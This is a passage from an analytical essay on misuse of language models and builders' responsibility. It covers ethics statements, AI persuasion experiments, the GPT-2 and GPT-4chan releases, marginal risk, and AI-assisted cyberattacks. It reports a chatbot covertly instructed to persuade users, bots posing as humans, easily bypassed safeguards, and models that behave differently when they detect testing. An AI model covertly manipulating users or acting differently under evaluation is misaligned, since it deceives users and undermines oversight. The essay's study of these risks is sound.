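An honest builder of almost any text generator would answer "yes" to questions 2 to 5. The answers would not distinguish GPT-J from a much more dangerous model, because the checklist doesn't cover how likely the misuse is, how serious it would be or whether people could do the same without the system. Leaving out crime also seems unwise, since respondents named it in the area they considered most vulnerable. Kaffee and colleagues describe checklists as a starting point for discussion, and this one could be useful in that way to a research group that has never talked about misuse.

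### What authors write about harm

Papers are a useful check on surveys because they show what researchers do when they are not answering questions about misuse. In 2021, ACL gave authors extra space for an ethics section but did not require one. Benotti and Blackburn (2022, *Ethics consideration sections in natural language processing papers*) found such sections in 90 of the 572 long papers from 2021 (15.7%). In 2022, the share was 23.3% (141 of 604).

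Benotti and Blackburn read the 90 ethics sections from 2021 and recorded which subjects each one covered, without judging how well. Of these sections, 74% covered benefits, 52% possible harms and 23% harms to vulnerable groups. Another 20% covered none of these, and most of those said only that the work had no risks, that the annotators had been paid fairly or that an ethics board had approved the study. So only 47 of the 572 papers, about 8%, described a possible harm in an ethics section. Fewer still must have discussed misuse, because they counted it together with errors, bias and problems in data collection.

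Papers that went through the conference's ethics review discussed harms more often than the others (69% compared with 43%), and also vulnerable groups (38% compared with 12%). The two figures for harms are slightly too high to average 52%, so one of the counts must be wrong, but the difference is large. Review may have made authors think harder, but reviewers also tended to flag sensitive work, which has more harms to discuss, and the conference accepted many of the flagged papers only on condition that the authors made changes.

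Some authors doubted they could write about ethics, or saw no point in it. Benotti and Blackburn recall hearing from one researcher whose supervisor laughed at the question.

For *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP* (2024), Karamolegkou, Hansen and colleagues collected 1,580 ethics statements from 2022 and 2023. Misuse was among the most frequent concerns, along with bias, privacy and misinformation. Mentions of misinformation increased in 2023, possibly because language models had become more widely available. But disclaimers were the most common kind of statement, and more than a third of the papers identified no ethical problem.

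Authors can overlook misuse even when they study attacks. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) examines papers on the security of language systems, a field whose methods a criminal might copy. Most of the sampled papers did not mention misuse, and some authors claimed that their work carried no risk or that nobody could misuse it. Papers on backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) were the most likely to mention misuse, and papers on adversarial attacks (which fool a model with altered input) were the least likely.

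The newest counts are from 2026. *What Limits Us?* (2026), which classifies the limitations that NLP authors report, records the potential for misuse 246 times, a prevalence of 1.53%. This probably understates their concern, since authors may discuss misuse under ethics instead. In the EMNLP 2025 checklists, about 47% of main-conference authors said they had discussed potential risks. That figure may be too high, because *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* found that some of them pointed to a limitations section that covered only technical details.

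Researchers also often mention a risk without doing much about it. *Incentives Of EdTech* (2026) reports that, among papers on language technology for education that raised the risk of bias, only 17% dealt with it directly or discussed it in depth. This finding concerns bias rather than misuse, but the pattern resembles the one in the survey by Kaffee and colleagues.

### Why researchers do not look further ahead

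Do, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *That's important, but*, interviewed 20 computer scientists at North American universities, including several who worked on NLP. They asked about unintended consequences, which include misuse, accidents and side effects. All 20 thought researchers should consider such consequences, but none did so proactively, even though 18 had already experienced unintended consequences of their own work.

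A sample of 20 cannot show how common this is, and people who know the interviewer cares about ethics are unlikely to call it unimportant. The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave. Many felt they had to publish quickly, and several wanted guidelines or examples of past mistakes. Some believed that good intentions made harm unlikely. One NLP researcher thought that anyone who wanted to produce fake news at scale "probably wouldn't even have used our model".

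That last argument is weaker than it sounds. WormGPT's creator used GPT-J when he could have looked for a more capable model. Criminals may prefer a mediocre model they can download to a better one that refuses their requests.

Other interviewees relied on their university's ethics board to spot the dangers, although such boards mainly exist to protect research participants. NLP researchers have rarely asked these boards about anything else. *Use of Formal Ethical Reviews in NLP Literature* (2021) analyses 58 papers that reported formal approval or consent procedures. Most concerned the collection or annotation of data, and only one had approval for a whole system.

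One NLP researcher told Do and colleagues that it was "extremely difficult to predict what can go wrong" before a product was in use. The researcher had put a prototype online, expecting few visitors, but the public submitted more than a million inputs designed to make it fail. The team spent nights fixing the system and eventually published a disclaimer.

Other interviews suggest that the problem was sometimes easy to see, which matters because it would be unfair to blame researchers for this kind of surprise if it were unavoidable. Another researcher changed topics after people on Reddit, who had watched a video of the project, pointed out something the researcher had not considered. A third had worked on computer vision that made it "easier for the NSA to spy on people", and said this was more or less why the agency was paying. A doctoral student's adviser had turned down an idea because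 of its possible negative uses.

Whether researchers can foresee a misuse therefore depends partly on whom they ask. In Douglas's terms, a team looks negligent if it could have learned of a danger by showing its work to a few outsiders but never did.

### Manipulation in experiments

Manipulation is a good test of foresight because respondents named it in 2022 and researchers have since measured it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first experiment, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

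AI moved opinions by about 14 points compared with the control group. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for hours. Coaching from the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve their results. AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person.

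Speed seems to matter because it lets AI make more claims. Unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the slowed-down version. False claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart, so a propagandist would have little reason to stick to the truth.

AI influenced actions as well as opinions. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, also found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, though some models were more persuasive than others.

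When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the effect of AI on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

These participants had also agreed to a conversation on a set topic, which a manipulator cannot normally arrange. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one with web search and other familiar features, recruited 3,160 American voters and let them get used to it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their views on a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. Others used the ordinary version, and some of them had a single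 openly persuasive conversation at the end.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero, and the one-point change in support could easily have been chance.

The chatbot had few opportunities. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers had added news stories and suggested questions about the economy. To estimate the effect on people whom the arguments reached, Velez and colleagues divided the average effect by the increase in the share of people who had heard at least one:

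effect on those reached = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

This is still only about a fifth of the effect of an open conversation, so lack of opportunity was not the whole explanation. A passing remark is probably less convincing than a sustained argument. Some participants also noticed; the covert group rated the chatbot as more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

Some features of the experiment made persuasion easier than usual. Few Americans have firm views on basic income, and the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. But the chatbot's instructions were deliberately restrained, and nobody had trained the model to persuade. Velez and colleagues add that even a small effect could matter in a close election.

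The results of the two experiments are more reassuring about a company that secretly steers its users than about a scammer. A romance scammer talks to one victim for weeks, and the victim wants the conversation to continue, which is much closer to the conditions under which AI was most persuasive. But neither experiment tested scams, and AISI found that models gave minimal practical help with complex crime.

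### What researchers have foreseen well and badly

Researchers have been good at predicting kinds of misuse. Hovy and Spruit wrote about machine-generated fake reviews in 2016, and respondents to a survey by Kaffee and colleagues named fraud a year before anyone advertised WormGPT. This supports the premise that builders can foresee some misuse, but categories as broad as "crime" and "manipulation" are hard to get wrong because they cover almost anything a criminal might do with a text generator.

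Researchers have been much worse at predicting how much harm a misuse would do and how it would happen. Estimating the danger of political manipulation from a single open conversation gives a figure about ten times as high as estimating it from the covert experiment. Even specialists like Velez and colleagues misjudged this. They expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter at least one mention of basic income, but after five weeks only a third had.

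Researchers have also underestimated how many people their work would reach. The team with the online prototype did not expect many users, and many of the academics who spoke to Do and colleagues considered their work too obscure or too preliminary to misuse.

Misuses that researchers have missed entirely are harder to identify, because a list of broad categories leaves few obvious gaps. Impersonation may have received too little attention, since it came up more often in Karamolegkou and colleagues' survey of 200 people than in authors' ethics statements. But some NLP researchers did think of it, since van Miltenburg's respondents named it in 2024.

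The university group could therefore predict without any research that fraudsters would use its style-imitating program to impersonate managers. To find out how many frauds the program would add, the group would have to compare it with the chatbots that fraudsters already have.

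## Whether restricting release prevents harm

A builder can only have a duty to take precautions that work. If criminals could get equally good help elsewhere, a group that lets everyone download its model does little wrong as far as misuse is concerned, but if restricting release would spare many victims, open release is hard to defend. Much of the dispute over release is about facts, which NLP researchers have argued over since 2019, when OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2.

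### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only the smallest of four versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, lists the misuses it feared: fake news, impersonation in emails and automated abuse on social media. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August while its staff and outside partners studied the risks. In its August update, OpenAI (2019) still planned to release the largest version but warned that a partner's findings or malicious use of the August model could change its plan. It released the largest version in November.

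Researchers at Cornell University, one of the partners, had asked people how credible they found text from three of the versions:

| Version | Released | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million parameters | May | 6.07 |
| 774 million parameters | August | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | November | 6.91 |

OpenAI cited the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to release the largest version. The difference looks small partly because the August model was already public. The largest version scored 0.19 points higher than the August model but 0.84 points higher than the May model. A developer who compares each release only with the previous one can make many small increases without ever assessing the total.

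A research centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the text generated by the largest version of GPT-2, but OpenAI considered the detector too unreliable to use alone.

Some researchers thought OpenAI had made too much of the danger. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". He did not object to staged release itself, which his institute had used for one of its own models. Others released larger language models between August and November, so by the end people could get some of what OpenAI was withholding elsewhere. OpenAI acknowledged this but kept to its schedule to give the field a complete example of a staged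 release. Jack Clark, its policy director, argued that AI researchers would need precedents for handling high-stakes work and would have to create them.

After nine months, OpenAI had found "no strong evidence of misuse". It had seen people discuss GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing, but no actual cases. The danger may have been small all along, so this doesn't show that the restriction worked. The period after November is a better test, since anyone could then download the largest version. In The Gradient, Andrey Kurenkov (2022) wrote that people had not used GPT-2 to cause harm. If he is right, there was little for the restriction to prevent. However, spam written with GPT-2 would be hard to tell from other spam, and OpenAI admitted that it could not know of every threat.

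A restriction on release can also fail. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service and planned to release the weights later. Solaiman recounts that the weights leaked after 12 days.

### GPT-4chan

On 3 June 2022, while the Metasurvey was still collecting answers, the AI researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher published a video about a model he called GPT-4chan. He had further trained GPT-J, the model that WormGPT's creator would later use, on more than three million threads from a message board full of racist and other hateful posts. His bots then posed as people on the same board and wrote over 30,000 posts in a few days. He also put the model on Hugging Face for anyone to download.

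Objections soon appeared on the model's page. In *Decision to Post*, KCramer could understand training and testing such a model, but not letting it post unfiltered. KCramer told Kilcher, "Someone is responsible for that content, and I think that someone is you." Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and safety researcher, wanted Hugging Face to restrict access to the model. She pointed out that medical researchers who want sensitive data often have to register, describe their project and sign an agreement.

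Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called the experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate", but the company at first kept the model available, with warnings and without the page's tool for trying it out. He thought researchers could learn from it about the limits of such models and of existing tests. Fortune (2022) reported that he cut off access after more than 1,000 downloads. Hugging Face first limited access, and the model had over 1,400 downloads by the time the company disabled access completely. One user had already put a copy on the Internet Archive, so the restriction made the model harder to find but did not take it out of circulation.

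Two Stanford professors, Percy Liang and Rob Reich, circulated a statement on 21 June condemning Kilcher's deployment of GPT-4chan, and 360 people had signed it by 5 July. The signatories accepted that there could be good reasons to train a model on toxic speech, such as detecting it. They objected that Kilcher had posted tens of thousands of hateful messages in a community linked to white-supremacist violence, without disclosing that a bot wrote them. They also thought that AI researchers lacked shared norms for releasing models and therefore needed to condemn clear cases of irresponsibility.

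The statement condemned what Kilcher did with his model, not his decision to publish it, so it is limited evidence about open release. Kilcher both built and deployed the model, so even someone who holds only deployers responsible could sign. Arvind Narayanan, who thinks most defences against misuse belong outside the model, signed it. Some Metasurvey respondents may have been thinking of GPT-4chan when they answered in June, but they were judging a different act, building and publicly releasing a system.

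In a press report kept by the AI Incident Database, Kilcher defended the posts by insisting that "nobody on 4chan was even a bit hurt", since users of the board expected such language. He defended the release by asking Oakden-Rayner for a concrete harm that people could not also do with GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words. He added that he had not published the code for his bots, and that most websites would block them anyway.

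Kilcher's critics replied that some harm is cumulative. One compared his demand for a concrete case to a polluter asking to see the lung cancer his smoke had caused. Kurenkov argued that GPT-4chan saved work for anyone who wanted to automate hate speech, because Kilcher had already done the training. He accepted that the model could help hate speech researchers, but thought Kilcher could have asked them to email him for access, as he did with the records of his bots' conversations. Kilcher conceded that the effect of more information "is never exactly zero" but doubted that it was significant here.

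That concession makes the disagreement one of degree. His original demand was too strict, because a tool can increase harm without making new kinds of harm possible. If it halves the work of a harassment campaign, more people may attempt one. But he was right that his critics needed to compare GPT-4chan with what was already available.

### Marginal risk

Researchers call the result of this comparison marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define it as the additional risk that open models create compared with existing technology, closed models or some other reference point. In terms of harm:

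marginal harm = harm with the release − harm without it

Imagine a free model that writes fluent business letters in English and in a language with few speakers. Fraudsters already have good tools for English, but their letters in the smaller language are so clumsy that they fool hardly anyone. These figures are invented:

| | English | Smaller language |
|---|---|---|
| Successful frauds a year without the model | 100 | 10 |
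| Successful frauds a year after its release | 100 | 100 |
| Frauds the release adds | 0 | 90 |
| Added losses, at €2,000 each | €0 | €180,000 |

If all the fraudsters switch to the new model because it is free, the police will find 100 frauds committed with it in each language. But in English all 100 would have happened without the new model, so the release does no harm there. In the smaller language it adds €180,000 in losses.

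A restriction can prevent at most the marginal harm, and usually prevents less. If the model leaked and a third of the extra frauds in the smaller language happened anyway, the restriction would save €120,000. Honest people also gain most where existing tools are worst, so a restriction would hurt them most in the smaller language too. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method measures the risk but does not weigh it against the benefits.

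They propose six steps for assessing a particular misuse:

1. Describe who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. Identify the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add.
5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The researchers applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. Being incomplete did not make those six wrong, but they could not show on their own that open models had increased the danger. The researchers were not disinterested, since some of them work for EleutherAI, Hugging Face and Meta, which have all released or hosted open models. However, they did not always find in favour of openness.

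In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for the automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers and defenders had long used tools for this and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. They judged the risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Open image generators let people without technical skill make such pictures of a particular person, and users can easily get round the safeguards. But because these models run on ordinary laptops and are already widely available, the researchers thought it was too late to stop their spread, and more practical to act against versions made specially for this purpose and against the distribution of the images. A release can therefore cause a great deal of harm that restricting the model later would hardly reduce.

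### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to selected organisations to find and repair flaws in their own software, and committed up to $100 million in free use. The aim was to give defenders a head start over attackers. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up from its predecessors, especially in simulated attacks with many stages.

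Sceptics suspected that Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities had been exaggerated, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores on several tests and its launch had not caused a catastrophe. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, found that some of these comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, while others used tests too easy to separate the two models. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a flaw that has already been identified. On the combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

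Finding flaws is a different skill, and here the gain was less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also sharply increased spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data whose maintainers had already used several AI tools. The start-up AISLE claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, but that may be easier than finding them from scratch in a large program.

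An attacker has to find a flaw and then exploit it. Other models could already do much of the finding, so releasing Mythos Preview to everyone would have added risk mainly by helping attackers exploit flaws. Epoch AI concluded that if such abilities became widely available, organisations would have to repair flaws much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks. This is good support for Anthropic's caution, but it is a prediction about a release that did not happen.

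This kind of restriction also helps only temporarily. A seven-month lead in April means a typical leading model would catch up in about November 2026 if the trend continued. Epoch AI's uncertainty range of three to thirteen months puts that date between July 2026 and May 2027. Defenders therefore had limited time to repair what they found, and a repair protects only the organisations that install it.

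### Attacks with open models and resold access

Software makers did use the time to repair flaws. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the developers of Linux, the widely used operating system, repaired more than a thousand flaws in its core in a single month. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) described repairs at record rates in September, when there was still no comparable rise in attacks.

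By late November, the British government's National Cyber Security Centre had announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the attackers combined programs designed for testing an organisation's defences with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to hosted models.

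The NCSC's account supports both sides of the dispute. Criminals do use open models, so builders can no longer dismiss this as speculation. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference that many of the models were old and their safeguards easy to overcome. In one case, an attacker gave a model only rudimentary instructions, and within 90 minutes it had found and exploited a flaw at a healthcare organisation in Argentina.

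But attackers also bought access to hosted models through resellers, so keeping the weights secret did not stop criminals from using those models. Without open models, some attackers would presumably have turned to the resellers. This might have cost them more, and the hosting companies could have closed the accounts they discovered. Neither Johnson nor Martin reports what share of the attacks relied on each source, so nobody can work out how many attacks a restriction would have prevented.

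The attackers did not exploit any new weaknesses either, according to NCSC officials in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The officials said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the incidents they had seen, but that the tools made attackers faster, cheaper and more thorough. The marginal risk would be zero by Kilcher's proposed test, which requires a harm that was impossible before, but not by the ordinary definition, because cheaper attacks let criminals attempt more of them.

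Restricting Mythos Preview could not affect these attacks, since older models were good enough for them. It could only delay attacks that need greater skill. Similarly, withholding a new open model today would not remove older ones from criminals' computers, but it would deny criminals an improvement. The size of that improvement is the marginal risk of releasing the model.

The new attacks also undermine the conclusion Kapoor and colleagues reached in 2024 that the risk was low. They had explicitly assumed, among other things, that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warned in September 2026 that AI was helping attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term, because automated defences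 were not yet mature enough to rely on.

### What openness gives researchers and defenders

Restricting release can also cause harm if it stops people from doing useful work. Kapoor and colleagues argue that researchers need a model's weights for several kinds of study, including how models work internally and how to make them safer. Other scientists need to repeat an experiment on exactly the same model, which they cannot do once a company has retired it. Safeguards can also hinder research. One group needed a model without filters to simulate behaviour on social media, because real people sometimes write abuse. Hospitals and banks can run an open model on their own computers without sending confidential data to anyone.

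These examples show that openness is useful, but not how much research depends on it. Many of the benefits require more than the weights. For instance, a researcher needs the training data to find out whether a model's biases come from it, and builders of open models often don't release that data. Some studies would need only the kind of access Oakden-Rayner proposed for GPT-4chan, where researchers register and explain their purpose.

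Registration suits a university laboratory better than a small organisation defending its own network. Project Glasswing helped such organisations indirectly, by repairing software they use, but it did not let them examine their own systems with Mythos Preview. Epoch AI notes that many defenders can search for flaws at the same time, so cheap open models could be valuable to them if AISLE is right about what those models can recognise. Criminals can run the same search and need only one flaw that the defenders have missed.

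Builders still have little evidence for comparing these benefits with the marginal risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) reports that most evaluations of open models do not systematically compare the models with existing tools. Testing has also become harder because leading models increasingly detect when they are being tested and may behave differently.

Even a careful comparison made at release can go out of date. Other people may train the model further and weaken its safeguards, or combine it with new software, as the attackers in the NCSC's account did. The framework therefore recommends deciding in advance which developments should trigger a new evaluation.

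## How researchers weigh social harm against technical progress

Even with an accurate estimate of marginal harm, a builder deciding whether to go ahead must judge how much harm an advance in NLP can justify. Some researchers think no advance could justify certain harms. In the Metasurvey, 74% of those who took a side agreed that ethics can sometimes be at odds with scientific progress, but the statement did not cover what researchers should do when that happens.

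Nissim (2026), in *Language, Language Models, and What We're Talking About*, describes a conflict between protecting users and studying language. Developers usually adjust a trained language model so that it writes less biased or offensive text, but this also makes the model a less faithful record of how people write. Nissim cites research suggesting that adjusted models are worse than the originals at capturing how people behave when they interact. A linguist studying prejudice might therefore want the original model, even though a company should not offer it to customers.

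### Three views of the conflict

One approach is to weigh the harms against the benefits and go ahead if the benefits are greater. Bird (2026) partly takes this approach in *Big AI is Accelerating the Metacrisis*. He counts as harms the environmental damage from data centres, the spread of fake news, the exploitation of data labellers and the crowding-out of small languages. He finds it difficult to conclude that the benefits of "Big AI", his term for the large AI companies and their products, outweigh these harms.

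Bird reaches that verdict partly by calling the promised benefits, such as an end to poverty, "imaginary". But some benefits already exist, and Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, lists early search engines, spam detection and searchable copies of old printed texts. Those examples are older than the systems Bird criticises, but organisations have also used recent models to repair software flaws, which should count as a benefit too.

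Adding up harms and benefits can also obscure who is harmed. If a program saves a million people one minute each and sends one innocent person to prison, the total benefit may outweigh the harm, but the prisoner has no reason to accept that result. People who find this intolerable may hold a second view, that some harms rule out research whatever its benefits.

Wilson describes an experiment that shows the difference between the two views. Researchers secretly posted a chatbot's arguments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people debate their opinions, to find out how persuasive the arguments were. When the moderators found out, they asked for an apology from the university and for the research not to be published. Someone who weighs harms against benefits would ask how much the results might help protect people from manipulation. Someone who holds the second view could object that the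 researchers had deceived people who never agreed to take part, and that no result could make up for it.

Defenders of the second view have to specify what they would rule out. Wilson advises researchers who publicly discuss bad projects to explain either how the team could have reached the same goal properly or why nobody should have pursued it. The Reddit experiment's goal seems to have been achievable properly, since Hackenburg and colleagues later measured AI persuasion with people who had agreed to a conversation. Banning the experiment's method would have held back research somewhat, but much less than banning the study of persuasion.

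According to the third view, unethical research is not progress. This view can rest on the meaning of the word. If "progress" means improvement, work that leaves people worse off does not qualify, however accurate it is. The view can also be a prediction that unethical research will turn out to be bad science, perhaps because a team that ignores the people in its data will also misunderstand the data.

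The prediction is sometimes right, but the Reddit experiment is hard to reconcile with it. People who do not know they are in an experiment may behave more naturally, so the deception could have made the results more accurate. The point about the word "progress" avoids this problem but is little help in practice, because someone who refuses to call the experiment progress still has to decide whether the researchers should publish a true result that they obtained by deceiving people.

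### The minority who saw no conflict

People with either of the first two views should have agreed with the Metasurvey's statement, because a drawback or a prohibition can hinder a discovery. People with the third view should have disagreed, and the respondents' comments suggest that some did.

A few comments cannot show how the rest of the 26% reasoned. But a researcher who thinks science should take priority in a conflict had little reason to disagree, because that view accepts that the conflict exists.

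Nobody can infer from these answers who thinks builders are responsible for misuse. All four combinations make sense:

| | Builders share responsibility for misuse | Builders do not |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics and progress can conflict | Likely misuse is a cost that builders must consider before release | The conflict is about researchers' own conduct, such as deceiving participants, and not about what fraudsters do later |
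| They cannot conflict | A system that mainly helps fraudsters is no advance, and its builders should have realised this | The research was sound, and a stranger's crime does not change that |

Of the respondents, 74% saw a possible conflict and 59% condemned the release of easily misused systems. If the same people took a side on both statements, at least 15% saw a conflict without condemning such releases, which matches or comes close to the combination in the top right.

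### The study of faces and sexual orientation

The three views lead to different answers about systems that predict psychological characteristics. In the Metasurvey, 48% called developing such systems "inherently unethical" and 52% disagreed. The word "inherently" expresses the second view.

In 2017 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski reported that a program could infer people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. They said they were exposing a threat to gay people's privacy and safety. Although the study was not about language, the Metasurvey's statement covered machine learning in general.

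Benotti and colleagues wrote a fictional abstract about the same kind of research for an ethics tutorial, adapting it from a real study that they don't name. They introduce it as an example of an unethical research question, biased data, a privacy violation, poor evaluation and claims that could seriously harm people. The abstract ends with the defence that organisations already use computer vision to detect intimate traits and that the findings therefore "expose a threat".

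That is a serious defence. If companies or governments can already do this, not publishing leaves the people at risk unaware of the danger and doesn't stop anyone who would harm them. Lawmakers are also more likely to act on a demonstration than on a rumour. If the researchers used widely available tools, a capable government would learn little from their paper that it could not have found out itself.

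Security researchers defend the publication of software flaws in much the same way, but they can usually expect someone to repair the flaw, whereas people can't change their faces to protect themselves. The main protection is the law, and gay people are in most danger where the law is against them. In such a country, publication might do little except show the police that the method is worth trying. Researchers could give much the same warning by testing products already on sale, or by approaching regulators and gay rights groups before publishing.

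The program would not have to work well to be dangerous. Suppose, with invented figures, that it correctly classifies 80% of gay men and 80% of straight men, and that the police use it on 1,000 men, 50 of whom are gay. It would label 40 of the gay men correctly, but it would also label 190 of the 950 straight men as gay. The share of those labels that are correct is:

40 / (40 + 190) ≈ 17%

Police who trusted the program would be wrong about five out of six of the men they arrested. A more accurate program would spare many of the straight men but expose more gay men, so better accuracy would not solve the ethical problem.

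The third view is that part of the science is doubtful. In the fictional abstract, the program uses grooming as well as the shape of the nose, so it may have learned how people present themselves in photographs. That is poor evidence for the abstract's claims about the biological origins of sexual orientation. But photographs could still reveal something private, whatever the reason, and a person who rejects the biological theory has to decide whether to publish that finding.

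The case for publishing a warning is stronger than the case for releasing a working model. Researchers can describe the danger and the evidence for it without giving anyone the model, and the people at risk would lose little if it were withheld.

### How the trait, the data and the user matter

Some Metasurvey respondents objected that the statement combined passing states, such as emotions, with lasting traits. Others said their answer depended on whether the law protects the trait, or on what information the system uses. Some predictions are also meant to help the person concerned. Philip Resnik, a professor of linguistics at the University of Maryland, studies how people's language relates to their underlying mental state, according to his ACL biography (2026).

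Who uses information can matter as much as what it contains. Crisis Text Line, a free non-profit service in the United States, answers messages from people in crisis. Wilson recounts that the service gave a for-profit company conversations with identifying details removed. Users had received a link to terms that explained how the service could share their data, but the public reaction was so hostile that the arrangement ended. Users who accepted counsellors reading their messages had not necessarily accepted a business using them.

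These invented cases separate the three factors:

| Prediction | Data | User | Main consideration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of suicide | Messages to a crisis service | Counsellors deciding whom to answer first | The writers asked for help, and a delay could be fatal |
| Risk of suicide | The same messages | An insurer setting prices | The insurer turns a request for help against the writers |
| Anger | A customer's complaint | The company's support staff | The customer is already expressing the emotion openly |
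| Sexual orientation | Photographs | Police in a country that punishes gay people | The people in the photographs gain nothing and could go to prison |

The first two cases differ only in the user, yet most people would probably approve of one and condemn the other. This makes it hard to argue that all such prediction is inherently wrong. A ban only on predicting sexual orientation would be easier to defend, because people can disclose their orientation if they want to, and it is hard to think of a good use that requires a machine to guess it.

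If anyone can download a model built for counsellors, insurers can use it too. A researcher may therefore have reason to restrict its release even if its predictions are harmless in counselling.

### What influential papers value

Researchers' papers give some idea of how they balance progress and harm in practice. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues studied 100 highly cited papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, drawn from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and annotated more than 3,500 sentences.

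For each sentence, they recorded which qualities the authors presented as desirable in research. They began with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier literature and added other values as they found them. They also judged how well each paper connected its project to a social need and whether it discussed possible negative effects.

| What the authors did | Share of papers |
|---|---|
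| Promoted performance | 96% |
| Promoted generalisation, meaning success beyond the original data or task | 89% |
| Promoted efficiency | 84% |
| Promoted novelty | 77% |
| Mentioned a need in society | 32% |
| Rigorously explained how the project served that need | 4% |
| Mentioned possible negative effects | 2% |

None of the papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons.

Pairs of annotators read 40% of the papers to check that their judgments were consistent. They agreed on 87% of decisions about individual sentences, but this figure overstates their consistency because most values are absent from most sentences. Kappa, a measure that corrects for chance agreement, was a moderate 0.45 for the values in each paper. It was higher for needs in society (0.60) and negative effects (0.79). Disagreements between annotators could change the exact percentages, but they could hardly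 explain the gap between 96% and 2%.

The figures are weaker evidence about NLP because the papers came from machine-learning conferences. The most recent papers were from 2019, a year before EMNLP introduced ethics review. Birhane and colleagues chose the papers for their influence, not at random, and researchers who develop general methods may have less to say about society than those who study hate speech. Authors also have limited space and write to please reviewers.

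Birhane and colleagues go further and argue that the field defines its main values in ways that concentrate power. Their finding that the share of papers with authors or funding from companies nearly doubled over the decade, to 79%, gives this some support. But a value such as efficiency can benefit different people, helping a large company train an even bigger model or a small university run a model on old computers.

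Nobody seems to have repeated the study on NLP papers alone. The closest follow-up is *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025). Jiang and colleagues labelled 1,032 sentences by hand, used them to build lists of words that signal each value, and applied the lists to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Abstracts in AI-related fields, including NLP, increasingly mentioned seven of the ten values studied. The paper does not give separate percentages for NLP, so its results cannot show how much more often NLP abstracts mentioned performance than social concerns.

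Their method is also one that Birhane and colleagues distrust, having found that automatic labelling favoured easily spotted values and missed those that authors express more subtly. A word list, for example, will find "state-of-the-art accuracy" more reliably than an indirectly worded doubt about whom a system might hurt.

### How much NLP research serves social needs

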